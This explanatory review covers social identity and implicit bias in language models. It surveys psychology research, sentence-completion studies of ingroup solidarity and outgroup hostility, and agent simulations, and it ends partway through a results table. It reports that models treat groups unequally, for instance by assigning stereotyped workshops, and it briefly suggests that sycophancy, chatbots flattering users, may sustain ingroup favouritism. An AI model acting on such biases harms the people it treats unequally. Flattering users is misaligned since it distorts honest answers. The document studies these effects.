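# Social identity bias in language models, and whether debiasing removes implicit associations

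## Social identity, implicit bias and the training of language models

Social identity bias is the tendency to describe or treat one's own group (the ingroup) better than other groups (outgroups). Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and researchers have more recently looked for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. Related research examines stereotypes that a model rejects when asked about them directly but follows when asked about something else. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Yet when it had to split two workshops between a married couple, Ben and Julia, it tended to give Ben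 the management workshop and Julia the wedding workshop.

Developers train models partly to stop them from making prejudiced statements, so the contrast raises the question of what that training changed. Most of the terms used to answer this question come from social psychology, and psychologists still dispute some of them.

### Groups that mean nothing

In the 1960s, a leading explanation of hostility between groups was that their interests clashed. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at Bristol, wanted to know how far he could reduce this clash and still see discrimination. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes how Tajfel's team asked participants aged 14 and 15 to guess the number of dots on a screen, or to say whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each participant which group their answer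 put them in, but had actually assigned the groups at random. A group defined by such an arbitrary label is called a minimal group.

Each participant next divided money between two other people, knowing only each person's code number and group. Participants could not award money to themselves, so favoring the ingroup brought no personal gain. The booklets offered fixed pairs of amounts, which let the experimenters distinguish between several motives. For example, the options might be 19 for the ingroup member and 25 for the outgroup member, 13 for each, or 7 for the ingroup member and 1 for the outgroup member. A participant who wants the ingroup to have as much as possible picks the first, one who wants to be fair picks the second, and one who wants the ingroup to come out ahead picks the third, even though it gives the ingroup member 12 less than the first.

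Fairness influenced participants' choices, but Tajfel and Turner (1979) report in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that when participants favored their ingroup, they cared more about the size of its lead over the outgroup than about its profit. Participants also came closer to maximizing the total payment when they divided money between two ingroup members than between two outgroup members, even though giving the outgroup pair more would have cost the ingroup nothing.

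The participants may have been guessing what the experimenters wanted. They knew only which group each stranger belonged to, so they may have concluded that they were supposed to use that information. Tajfel and Turner reply that few participants had any idea of the hypothesis when questioned afterwards, and that those few did not always conform to it. They add that guessing would not fully explain the results, since the same hint could as easily have led participants to split the money evenly or to work together to get as much as possible from the experimenters.

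A newer and more fundamental objection is that people divide resources unequally even without groups. In *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025) report seven preregistered experiments with over 1,400 people, none of whom were assigned to groups. Participants learned that another person had made the same estimate as they had or a different one, or had got the same or a different result from a coin flip. In the three experiments that measured amounts, they gave 43.1% more money to people who matched them. Ramsey suggests, in the University of Sydney's *discrimination can arise from individual random differences* (2025), that noticing a difference sets off a conflict signal in the brain along with negative emotion. Tajfel and Turner had earlier replied to explanations of this type that openly random assignment to groups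 produced more discrimination than similarity between individuals did. This reply is weaker than it seems, because people assigned to the same group by chance also share an outcome, which is all that matching participants shared in the coin-flip experiments.

Ingroup favoritism is better established than its explanation. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Spuntrup (2025) studied minimal groups well outside the usual pool of Western students. According to a review by Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, Rahal and Spuntrup found favoritism in every country, though its size varied. The reviewers also note that reminders of egalitarian values reduce the effect and that appeals to loyalty or competition increase it.

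### Social identity theory, and the two halves of bias

Tajfel and Turner built social identity theory to explain these results. They assume that people want to think well of themselves, that part of a person's self-image comes from the groups they belong to, and that people judge a group by comparing it with other groups. It follows that people will look for comparisons that favor their own group, even when nothing material is at stake. According to the theory, this happens only if a person sees the group membership as part of who they are, the situation allows a comparison that matters, and the outgroup is a relevant comparison.

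The pattern of bias that social identity theory describes can be measured in language models, but the theory's psychological explanation does not transfer easily to them. There is no good reason to think a text predictor has a drive for self-esteem, and a model that completes a sentence beginning "We are" does not belong to a "we" in Tajfel and Turner's sense. The measurable pattern has two parts. Ingroup solidarity is more positive language or treatment for the ingroup than for the outgroup, and outgroup hostility is more negative language or treatment for the outgroup than for the ingroup.

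Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues that favoritism toward one's own group is distinct from hostility toward other groups. In a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, Brewer and Donald Campbell found that almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as honesty and friendliness. The correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was essentially zero. Brewer also points to versions of the minimal group experiment in which participants hand out negative outcomes instead of rewards. The bias largely disappears in these versions, which suggests that people are more willing to help their own group than to harm another.

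That last piece of evidence now looks weaker than the first. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which some experiments show the gap between rewards and costs and others do not. Tajfel's participants, who gave up ingroup profit to widen a lead, also do not seem to have been moved by affection alone. These findings are still compatible with Brewer's broader claim that ingroup attachment can exist without outgroup hostility and that perceived threat often links them. Among Black South Africans, for instance, identification with the ingroup was associated with negative attitudes toward Afrikaners but not toward English-speaking Whites.

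*With malice toward none* (2014) argues that ingroup favoritism is a prime cause of discrimination, and that unequal treatment arises at least as readily from helping an advantaged group as from harming a disadvantaged one. A language model could therefore discriminate without producing any hostile language, and a filter for hostile language would not detect it.

### Explicit and implicit bias in people

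Explicit bias is bias that appears in answers to direct questions about a group or stereotype. Psychologists measure it in people with questionnaires, but respondents can distort their answers. They therefore developed indirect tests, the best known of which is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), introduced in 1998. An implicit association is a link between a group and an attribute that appears in such a test, and the term implies nothing about consciousness.

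The usual procedure can be illustrated with flowers and insects. A test-taker practices sorting words with two response keys, first flowers from insects, then pleasant words from unpleasant ones. In the next round, one key serves for both flowers and pleasant words, and the other for both insects and unpleasant words. The pairing then switches, so that flowers share a key with unpleasant words. Most people are slower in the second arrangement. The score is roughly the average difference in response time between the two arrangements, divided by the spread of that person's response times. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, explain that someone who recognizes "tulip" as a flower faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words associates flowers more strongly with pleasantness. Replacing flowers and insects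 with young and old faces, or with White and Black names, gives a measure of social bias.

The IAT score is a difference between two pairings, so it cannot separate warmth toward one group from coldness toward the other, a distinction that Brewer draws.

Researchers also disagree about the larger question of what the Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures. *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the implicit association test and explicit self-report measures* (Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues, 2005) found an average correlation of .24 between IAT scores and self-reports across 126 studies, which means the two share only about 6% of their variation. Defenders of the IAT have read this gap as a sign that it picks up something self-report misses. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, modeled data from several methods together and found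 no evidence of a separate implicit construct. A blog post, *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), adds that different implicit measures agree poorly with one another, which would be hard to explain if they all measured the same thing. Inzlicht, in *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, notes that people can predict their own scores surprisingly well, which counts against the popular idea that the test reveals *unconscious* bias.

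The dispute is also about how well IAT scores predict behavior, and estimates of this have mostly fallen. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, found an average correlation of .274 between IAT scores and behavior, judgments or bodily responses. The average for self-report was .361, although self-report did worse on socially sensitive topics. For Black–White bias, their IAT figure was .236. A review by Oswald and colleagues (2013) found .148. Greenwald (2015) attributes most of that gap to the Oswald team's decision to include correlations that no theory predicted, and argues that even small effects matter when they affect many people or the same person many times. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* reports an even lower figure, .079 across 250 outcomes.

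Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, pooled 217 research reports covering 36,071 people. When implicit and explicit measures were entered together, each made a small separate contribution to predicting intergroup behavior (.14 for implicit and .11 for explicit). The variation around the average is more informative. The thirteen studies with the most favorable methods averaged .37, and the six with the least favorable averaged .02. One favorable feature was measuring behavior toward two groups relative to each other, with both present, rather than judgments about a member of one group alone. Most of the studies were far too small to detect the effects being tested.

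Recent work suggests that self-reported attitudes predict behavior better than indirect measures do. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,108 studies, finds that implicit and explicit attitudes each have a small separate effect, and that the explicit effect is larger. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) reports a study of 2,114 White Americans designed jointly by researchers from opposing camps. Self-report explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behavior, and indirect measures explained about 2.5% beyond what self-report explained. The researchers agree on these figures but disagree about whether they are encouraging.

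This evidence suggests that an IAT score is a poor guide to what a particular person will do, but it does not show how well an association test predicts what a language model will do. The human studies test whether people with higher scores discriminate more than people with lower ones. An auditor of a single model wants to know whether its associations on a topic carry over into its decisions on that topic, and only tests on models can show that.

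### Associations without a mind

Some psychologists now think that the IAT reflects regularities in a person's surroundings more than private prejudice. On this view, which Apsel and Jones favor, people learn without trying which things tend to occur together, and frequent pairings come to mind faster whatever people believe about them. Language contains many such pairings, including ones unrelated to social groups. For example, the verb "cause" often appears with words like "damage" and "illness", while "restore" appears near "peace" and "health". People rate both verbs as neutral, but their responses on implicit tasks still reflect these negative and positive associations.

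In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan showed that word statistics alone can reproduce IAT results. They worked with word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a list of numbers (a vector) so that words which appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. For a word *w* and two sets of attribute words, *A* (say, pleasant) and *B* (unpleasant), they computed

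$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and compared the average score of one group of words with that of another. Flowers came out more pleasant than insects. European American names came out more pleasant than African American ones, and male names sat closer to career words than female names did.

Embeddings have no motives, such as protecting self-esteem or hiding bias, so the result shows that text can transmit these associations without any motive in the model. It does not show that people acquire them in the same way. Auditors also can't simply repeat the method on a current chatbot because, as Bai and colleagues point out, companies often keep the internals of their models private, and measurements on embeddings miss much of how a model behaves after further training.

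### How a chatbot gets its manners

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. They first produce a base model by training a network on a very large body of text to predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network to maximize the sum of $\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over the text, which means giving high probability to what people wrote. If writers put women's names near weddings more often than near management, a network that learns this pattern will predict the text better than one that does not.

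The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers continue training the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) compared models from before and after this stage, since most models that consumers use have been through it.

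In preference training, people (or other models) look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A common recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to those choices and then trains the chatbot to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *r* is the predicted rating of answer *y* to request *x*, and the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage. All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested had gone through training of this type. A model with such further training, on instructions and human preferences, is an aligned model.

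Explicit debiasing is any training, data filtering or instruction intended to stop a model from expressing bias. Developers can apply it at each stage. They can remove text before the first, write even-handed example answers for the second, and tell raters to mark down prejudice in the third. Whoever deploys the finished model can also instruct it to treat people equally.

The rating step may be one reason Ben keeps getting the management workshop. Raters can see what is wrong with a sexist sentence, but an answer that has Ben lead one workshop and Julia the other looks reasonable, because somebody has to lead each. The bias exists only across many such answers, and raters judge them a pair at a time. Where the ratings don't favor a change, the penalty for drifting keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. This explanation is a conjecture, but it doesn't require anything hidden or deceptive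 in the model.

### What "removing bias" can mean

A developer who reports having removed a bias could mean that the model no longer expresses it, no longer acts on it, or no longer represents the association. Direct questions and samples of generated text can test the first claim. Testing the second requires having the model make enough decisions about people for a pattern to show. Testing the third requires examining the model's internals.

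Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another. GPT-4's workshop assignments reflected a stereotype that its statements did not. A model can also represent a stereotype that appears in neither its statements nor its decisions, and some tasks require this. For example, a model with no trace of the link between women and weddings could not recognize a sexist joke about it. Completely erasing such associations is therefore a strange goal for a general-purpose model, though it might suit a narrow one that only ranks job applicants.

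Association tests of chatbots fit none of the three neatly. As with a direct question, the tester reads the model's output, but here the output is a set of word pairings that no user would ask for. The tester treats these pairings as evidence about the model's decisions or internals. Research on people gives a reason to check that inference. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, found that psychologists can shift people's implicit scores, but that these shifts did not account for changes in behavior. A debiasing method that lowers a model's association score might likewise leave its hiring recommendations unchanged.

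## How models complete sentences about "us" and "them"

The most direct way to look for social identity bias in a language model is to have it write sentences about "us" and "them" and compare their tone. Hu and colleagues did this with 77 models in a study published in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. Their June 2024 preprint covers only 56 models, but its appendix gives many of the results model by model.

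### How the test works

Hu and colleagues gave each model the words "We are" or "They are" and let it continue for up to 50 tokens. They discarded very short sentences and any that shared a run of five words with another, which usually removed 40 to 70 percent of the output. They generated more until they had at least 1,000 usable sentences of each kind. A classifier then labeled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. It was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, that other researchers had trained to recognize sentiment in tweets.

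If "We are" sentences are positive more often than "They are" sentences, Hu and colleagues count this as ingroup solidarity. If "They are" sentences are negative more often, they count it as outgroup hostility. They estimated each gap with a logistic regression, which relates the odds of an outcome to several factors at once. For solidarity, the regression is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta_1\,\text{We}+\beta_2\,\text{TTR}+\beta_3\,\text{Length}$$

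where *p* is the probability that a sentence is positive and *We* is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. *TTR* is the number of different words in the sentence divided by the total number of words, and together with length it adjusts for differences in the quality of the text. The regression for hostility has the same form, with negative sentences as the outcome and *They* in place of *We*. In both, $e^{\beta_1}$ is an odds ratio: the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other, so that 1 means no difference.

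Suppose a model writes 1,000 "We are" sentences, of which 500 are positive, and 1,000 "They are" sentences, of which 340 are positive. The odds of a positive sentence are 500/500, or 1, for "We are" and 340/660, or about 0.52, for "They are". The odds ratio is about 1.94, which means the odds are 94% higher for "We are". Hu and colleagues would describe this as a "We are" sentence being 94% more likely to be positive, but the probability is only 47% higher, at 50% compared with 34%.

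Odds ratios can also make a difference look large when the outcome is rare. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues report a hostility ratio of 7.90 for LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, and 2.57 for OPT-IML-30B, an instruction-tuned Meta model. Per 1,000 sentences of each kind, LLaMA-13B produced 141 negative "They are" sentences and 20 negative "We are" sentences, while OPT-IML-30B produced 383 and 197. Despite its much lower ratio, OPT-IML-30B produced more than twice as many negative sentences about "them", and the absolute gap between its two counts was also larger.

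### Base models and the web text behind them

The bare prompt worked with 56 models, most of them base models. All but four showed ingroup solidarity and all but six showed outgroup hostility. Across all 56, Hu and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility. In the preprint's counts, 48% of "We are" sentences were positive and 12% were negative, compared with 32% and 22% of "They are" sentences. So most sentences about "them" were not negative, even in models that had almost no training against prejudice.

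To compare the models with people, Hu and colleagues collected sentences with the same openings from four large bodies of web text that developers often use for training. The odds ratios in this human text were 1.68 for solidarity and 1.70 for hostility. Of the 56 models, 44 did not differ significantly from the human average on solidarity, and 42 did not on hostility. This does not establish that they match it, because 2,000 sentences per model leave a lot of uncertainty. In the preprint's pooled analysis of all the models, the gaps are somewhat larger than in the human text.

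The human average also depends on the choice of text. In the preprint, the hostility ratio is 1.43 for The Pile, a collection that includes specialist sources such as scientific papers, and 2.21 for C4, a broad sample of web pages. Base models show a gap of roughly this size, as expected, because they are trained to reproduce patterns in such text. Within model families, larger models showed no difference in solidarity and very slightly more hostility.

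### Did alignment shrink the gap?

The bare prompt does not work with most chatbots. GPT-4 typically replied that the message seemed incomplete and asked for more context. When Hu and colleagues instead asked it for help finishing a sentence, it kept producing close variants of "We are ready to tackle any challenge that comes our way." To get more varied answers, they put a random sentence from C4 before a request for a sentence starting with "We are" or "They are".

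The gaps were smaller with this instruction prompt. Most odds ratios were below 2, and several models showed no significant gap on one or both measures. In the preprint, GPT-4's odds ratios were 1.04 for solidarity and 1.00 for hostility.

Solidarity was more persistent than hostility. Of the 28 models the preprint lists as tested with the instruction prompt, 13 showed solidarity and only two showed hostility at a significance level of 0.001. Negative sentences are rarer, which makes a hostility gap harder to detect, but many of the hostility estimates were also close to 1 or below it. A likely reason is that human raters penalize insults to "them" but not praise for "us". Hu and colleagues suggest that the remaining solidarity may be linked to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. The pattern fits Brewer's argument that people can favor their own group without being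 hostile to others.

It is tempting to credit training for the smaller gaps, but the prompt changed as well. The preprint has results with both prompts for seven models:

| Model | Solidarity, bare prompt | Solidarity, instruction prompt | Hostility, bare prompt | Hostility, instruction prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.94 | 1.32 | 8.66 | 1.27 |
| J2-Jumbo-Instruct | 2.01 | 1.45 | 2.03 | 1.14 |
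| text-davinci-003 | 2.61 | 1.29 | 1.89 | 1.59 |
| Dolly2.0-3B | 2.31 | 1.19 | 2.69 | 1.89 |
| Dolly2.0-7B | 1.80 | 0.98 | 1.70 | 1.43 |
| Dolly2.0-12B | 1.96 | 0.99 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| text-bison@001 | 0.96 | 1.54 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The hostility ratio of Gemma-7B-IT, a Google model, fell from 8.66 to 1.27 between the two tests, although nobody retrained the models. Solidarity fell in five of the seven models and rose in the other two. The random context may explain much of these changes because it gives the model a subject to write about, so the completion depends less on what the pronoun alone suggests.

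The comparison most relevant to today's chatbots is between preference-tuned models and their base models. Hu and colleagues found lower solidarity and hostility in the preference-tuned models, but they gave those models the instruction prompt and the base models the bare one, so the prompts may explain some of the difference. Their comparison of instruction-tuned models with base models is cleaner because all the models could respond to the bare prompt. In that comparison, tuning reduced the hostility ratio, by about a quarter according to the preprint, but did not reduce solidarity. However, the tuned models (OPT-IML, BLOOMZ and Dolly 2.0) are early ones that had no preference training.

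Adding context does not always shrink the gap. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues also showed some base models a conversation between a person and an assistant, in which another person then asks for help completing the sentence. Every model tested this way showed significant hostility, which clearly exceeded solidarity. Hu and colleagues suspect this was because the conversations contained negative remarks about outgroups. So preference training may well reduce hostility, but these comparisons can't separate its effect from the prompt's.

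### Training on partisan tweets

Hu and colleagues tested whether training text causes the gap by further training 12 models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on posts by US Republicans or Democrats. The solidarity ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the hostility ratio from 1.83 to 6.50. One small GPT-2 model wrote of "the evil Democrats who have failed America" after training on Republican posts, and described its targets as "just as despicable as Trump supporters" after training on Democratic posts.

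Partisan training mostly changed how the models wrote about "them", so the rise in the solidarity ratio does not mean that the models became warmer about "us". The regression in the preprint implies that the odds of a positive "We are" sentence barely changed, while the odds of a positive "They are" sentence fell by 59%. The odds of a negative sentence roughly doubled for "We are" and rose about sevenfold for "They are". Because the ratio compares two groups, it can't show on its own whether a model favors the ingroup more or has become colder toward the outgroup.

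Hu and colleagues then tested whether removing certain sentences from the tweets would prevent the increase. They searched for sentences containing words such as "we" or "they" and scored them with VADER, a tool that rates sentiment using a dictionary. They removed half or all of the positive "we" sentences, half or all of the negative "they" sentences, or the same share of both, and trained the smallest GPT-2 model on each version of the data.

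Removing half of the sentences made little difference. Removing all the sentences of one kind reduced the bias further. When Hu and colleagues removed all the sentences of both kinds, the gaps returned to the level of the original model or fell below it, and the solidarity ratio dropped almost to 1.

This is good evidence that the training text causes the gap, because the rest of the procedure stayed the same. The filtering is less convincing as a debiasing method. It removed almost exactly what the test measures, so a low score afterwards is unsurprising. A model could still learn partisan hostility from a sentence like "Democrats are ruining this country", which contains no "they", and the test might not detect it. Removing half the sentences had only a weak effect, which suggests that a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues add that such filtering could make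 the training data less representative of the range of people's views.

The experiment also does not show what changes inside a model when the gap grows or shrinks.

### Sentences from real conversations

People rarely ask a chatbot to complete the words "They are", so Hu and colleagues searched two public collections of conversations for sentences with the same openings. WildChat contains over half a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models. The search produced 25,395 sentences. Models wrote 20,754 of them, and users wrote the rest.

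The odds ratio for solidarity was 1.80 in the models' sentences and 1.86 in the users' sentences. For hostility, it was 1.57 in the models' sentences and 2.58 in the users'. The models' sentences were about as positive about "us" as the users' were, and less negative about "them".

These gaps are larger than one would expect from GPT-4's near-parity with the instruction prompt. The preprint reports ratios of 1.71 and 1.40 for ChatGPT's responses alone in WildChat, which include responses from both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that users' biased messages may influence the models, or that the effects of alignment may weaken over a long conversation.

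The pattern may also come partly from what users request. People ask chatbots to write advertisements, cover letters and dialogue for villains, so much of the "we" in these conversations may be in the voice of a client or a character. An advertisement, for example, needs sentences such as "We are proud to offer." The study shows that the pattern occurs in ordinary use, but it can't show how much comes from the model rather than the request. Researchers would need to compare similar requests about ingroups and outgroups to find out.

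### Ten Chinese models

Most of the models in this study were trained mainly on English text, and all the prompts were in English. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to Mandarin in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns and Social Groups*. They collected 297,600 responses from five base models and five instruction-tuned ones, from developers including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. They also varied the opening words, adding phrases such as "We believe" and "They often".

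Each sentence's sentiment label was the majority vote of three classifiers. In a sample of 200 sentences, the labels matched the judgment of three native speakers 83.5% of the time. Perspective API, a service that scores text from 0 to 1 for rude or disrespectful language, provided a separate measure of toxicity. The two measures can differ because criticism of a policy is negative but harmless, and a compliment that relies on a stereotype about women may do harm despite being positive.

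Nearly every model had odds ratios above 1 on both sentiment measures. Many of these ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2, especially among instruction-tuned models, and Liu and colleagues call such effects modest. The base models showed clearly more hostility than solidarity. As in the English study, the comparison between base and tuned models is imperfect, because Liu and colleagues had to add context sentences for tuned models that refused the bare prompt.

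Tuning did less to reduce the toxicity gap. "They" sentences typically scored 0.01 to 0.04 higher than "we" sentences on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is too small to mean much for any particular sentence, but "they" sentences scored higher in nearly all models.

Mandarin also allows a test that English does not, because it has two written forms of "they". One refers only to women, and the other is the default for men, mixed groups and groups of unspecified gender. Several models, mostly base models, produced more toxic text after the feminine form. In instruction-tuned models, negative sentiment was about equally likely after either form. A check based on sentiment alone could therefore miss a difference in how a model writes about women.

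Liu and colleagues also named 240 social groups in their prompts, in the form "As X, we are" and "As X, they are". In Qwen3-8B-Base, an Alibaba base model, the sentiment gaps were largest for groups defined by gender, race or nationality, with odds ratios typically above 1.4. For ethnic groups within China, the odds ratios were close to 1 or reversed. The toxicity gap reversed for groups defined by sexual orientation, with "we" sentences more toxic than "they" sentences. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training may protect some sensitive categories more than others, but this can't easily explain the sentiment results, which come from a base model. Differences in how Chinese websites discuss these groups could produce the same pattern.

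Finally, Liu and colleagues examined 4,079 Chinese sentences from WildChat. The models' sentences showed significant gaps on both sentiment measures, while the users' sentences showed no significant gaps. This is the opposite of what one would expect if biased users were causing the models' bias. The researchers treat this part as exploratory because only 493 of the sentences came from users and all the models were versions of ChatGPT.

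### Political personas

In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) tested five newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok-3.0, Meta's Llama-3.1, Google's Gemma-2.0 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-3.1. They asked each for distinct, creative sentences starting with "We are" or "They are", first with no political identity and then in the role of an American conservative or liberal.

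GPT-4.1, rather than a sentiment classifier, rated each sentence for us-versus-them bias from 0 (none) to 100 (the maximum). On 500 sentences that people had also rated, its scores differed from theirs by 12.6 points on average.

When the models had no political role, their average score for "We are" sentences ranged from 53 for Llama-3.1 to 85 for GPT-4.1. For "They are" sentences, it ranged from 45 for GPT-4.1 to 64 for Llama-3.1. Prama and colleagues conclude that all five models showed ingroup solidarity and that all except DeepSeek-3.1 showed outgroup hostility. DeepSeek-3.1's exception is puzzling because it scored 60.5 on hostility, higher than GPT-4.1's 45.2.

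I would not put much weight on these averages in any case.

The judge gave "We are advocates for evidence-based policymaking and scientific progress" the maximum hostility score of 100, the same as "They are evil and should be eliminated". The most typical "They are" sentences in this condition described beautiful creatures, in one case with "shimmering scales and flowing manes". Average hostility scores of 45 or more for sentences like these suggest that the judge was responding to something besides hostility toward people.

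Comparisons between roles are more informative because the judge and scale stay the same. GPT-4.1's hostility score rose from 45.2 with no political role to 68.6 as a liberal and 87.2 as a conservative. The conservative role produced more hostility than the liberal one in all five models, though only slightly more in Llama-3.1 (94.7 against 91.4). When the prompt also told the model to write about the opposing side, hostility rose by another 9.1% on average for the liberal role and 7.7% for the conservative one.

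Prama and colleagues also report that the liberal role generally produced at least as much ingroup solidarity as the conservative role. Llama-3.1, for example, scored 92.2 in the liberal role and 76.3 in the conservative one. This finding is less secure because the paper's results for Gemma-2 conflict. The liberal role scores higher in one part of the paper (85.5 against 81.4) and lower in another (88.3 against 92.7).

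A model that writes hostile sentences as a conservative was told to imitate one, so the scores reflect how the model portrays partisans. Prama and colleagues did not compare these portrayals with sentences by real conservatives and liberals. The result still matters to anyone who deploys a chatbot, because a few words in a prompt changed the model's tone considerably without further training.

The paper also tested OLMoE, a small open model, which scored only 20.0 on solidarity and 12.7 on hostility when given no political role. It attributes the low scores to OLMoE's training data, which it describes as factual and free of social media. The tweet experiment makes this explanation plausible, but OLMoE also differs from the other models in ways besides its data. The paper also proposes a training method for neutralizing the gap.

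The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so the figures do not cover the systems most people use at the end of 2026.

### What the sentences can and can't measure

"They" does not always refer to people. A model can continue "They are" with a sentence about shoes or dragons, and a negative remark about shoes is not outgroup hostility. To account for this, Hu and colleagues sorted the sentences from 51 models into 60 topics in the preprint and added topic to the regressions. After this adjustment, 44 models still showed solidarity and 37 showed hostility. Some of the largest hostility ratios fell, LLaMA-13B's from 7.90 to 5.23 and Llama 2-7B's from 3.87 to 2.36. Differences in subject matter explain part of the gap, but not most of it. Adjusting for topic may also remove some real bias, if a model tends to bring up crime when it writes about "them".

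Second, Hu and colleagues named a group in the prompt, as in "As women, we are" and "As women, they are". Both sentences are about the same people, and only the point of view differs. The odds ratios were similar to those from the bare prompt. This is the better answer to the objection, but they tried it only on the smallest GPT-2 model. The Chinese study used the same kind of prompt with far more groups and found that the gap depends heavily on which group the prompt names.

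The title of a commentary on the study, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, goes further than the evidence, because a base model's "we" refers to whoever seems to be writing. That may be a sports club in one sentence and a customer service department in the next. For example, BLOOM-1.1B wrote "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience this has caused to you". The classifier labeled this polite apology negative, so it counted against ingroup solidarity.

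This problem probably works in the other direction more often. Organizations use "We are" to introduce themselves in flattering terms. The same habit would produce a gap in the human web text, so the human baseline can't rule out this explanation. Praising one's own organization is a kind of ingroup favoritism, but it may have more to do with selling things than with the motives Tajfel and Turner described.

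Filtering out repeated sentences could also distort the results, because it removes different shares of the two kinds of sentence. In the preprint, 62% of GPT-4's "We are" sentences passed the filter, compared with 84% of its "They are" sentences. For J2-Jumbo-Instruct with the bare prompt, the figures were 8% and 41%. If the discarded sentences were mostly stock phrases about being ready for any challenge, the test understates how positive these models usually are about "us". In the Chinese study, only 15% of the "we" sentences from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B passed. Liu and colleagues point out that most sentences from the other tuned models passed, and that those models still showed outgroup gaps.

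Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten other ways of measuring sentiment, including dictionaries, and the results broadly agreed. But all of these methods measure sentiment, not hostility. "They are starving", for example, is negative but may express sympathy. One Chinese model wrote that "they" (in the feminine form) are often labeled "bad women", which could equally be an example of prejudice or a complaint about it. Hu and colleagues accept that their method can't identify hostility in a single sentence and offer it only as a measure of a model's overall tendency.

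Even an accurate measure of hostility would not show how a model treats people when it has to choose between them. In the preprint, GPT-4 had almost no gap between "We are" and "They are" sentences, but it followed a gender stereotype when Bai and colleagues had it assign workshops. The two tests measure different biases, so a low score on the sentence test is no evidence about bias in the workshop assignments.

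## How model agents treat arbitrary groups

Researchers run models as agents to study how they treat members of different groups, which sentences about "us" and "them" don't show. Each copy of a model plays one participant, and its answers count as actions toward the others. Several of these studies use minimal groups, so nothing the model has read about real groups can directly explain a difference in treatment.

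### Five hundred turns with Kappa and Tilon

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) simulated a society of 20 agents, split evenly between two groups with invented names, Kappa and Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent met another at random and chose one of six actions: compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, acknowledge neutrally, gossip or criticize. The general instructions did not mention groups or competition.

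Each agent had a trust score for every other agent, from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. The model chose the actions, and fixed rules updated the scores. A compliment added 0.15, cooperation 0.20 and an alliance offer 0.10. A neutral acknowledgment changed nothing, gossip subtracted 0.05 and criticism subtracted 0.15. Friendly actions raised trust on both sides. Before each choice, the model received its agent's current scores.

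Lee ran three versions of the experiment: one with the group labels hidden, one with them visible, and one with visible labels and scarcity. In the scarcity version, an agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. Lee ran each version 20 times on each of six open models, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters each.

The more direct of Lee's two main measures is the action difference,

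$$H=\overline{\Delta t}_{\text{in}}-\overline{\Delta t}_{\text{out}}$$

where the two terms are the average changes in trust produced by an action toward an ingroup member and by one toward an outgroup member. The other is the trust gap at the end of the run, which is an agent's average trust in its ingroup minus its average trust in the outgroup.

| Model | Action difference, labels visible | Action difference, scarcity | Trust gap, labels visible | Trust gap, scarcity |
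|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | +0.054 | +0.028 | +0.100 | +0.062 |
| Falcon | +0.021 | +0.018 | +0.046 | +0.043 |
| Mistral | +0.022 | +0.010 | +0.038 | +0.013 |
| Llama | +0.019 | +0.008 | +0.033 | +0.009 |
| Gemma | +0.018 | +0.017 | +0.033 | +0.031 |
| OLMo | +0.011 | +0.001 | +0.014 | 0.000 |

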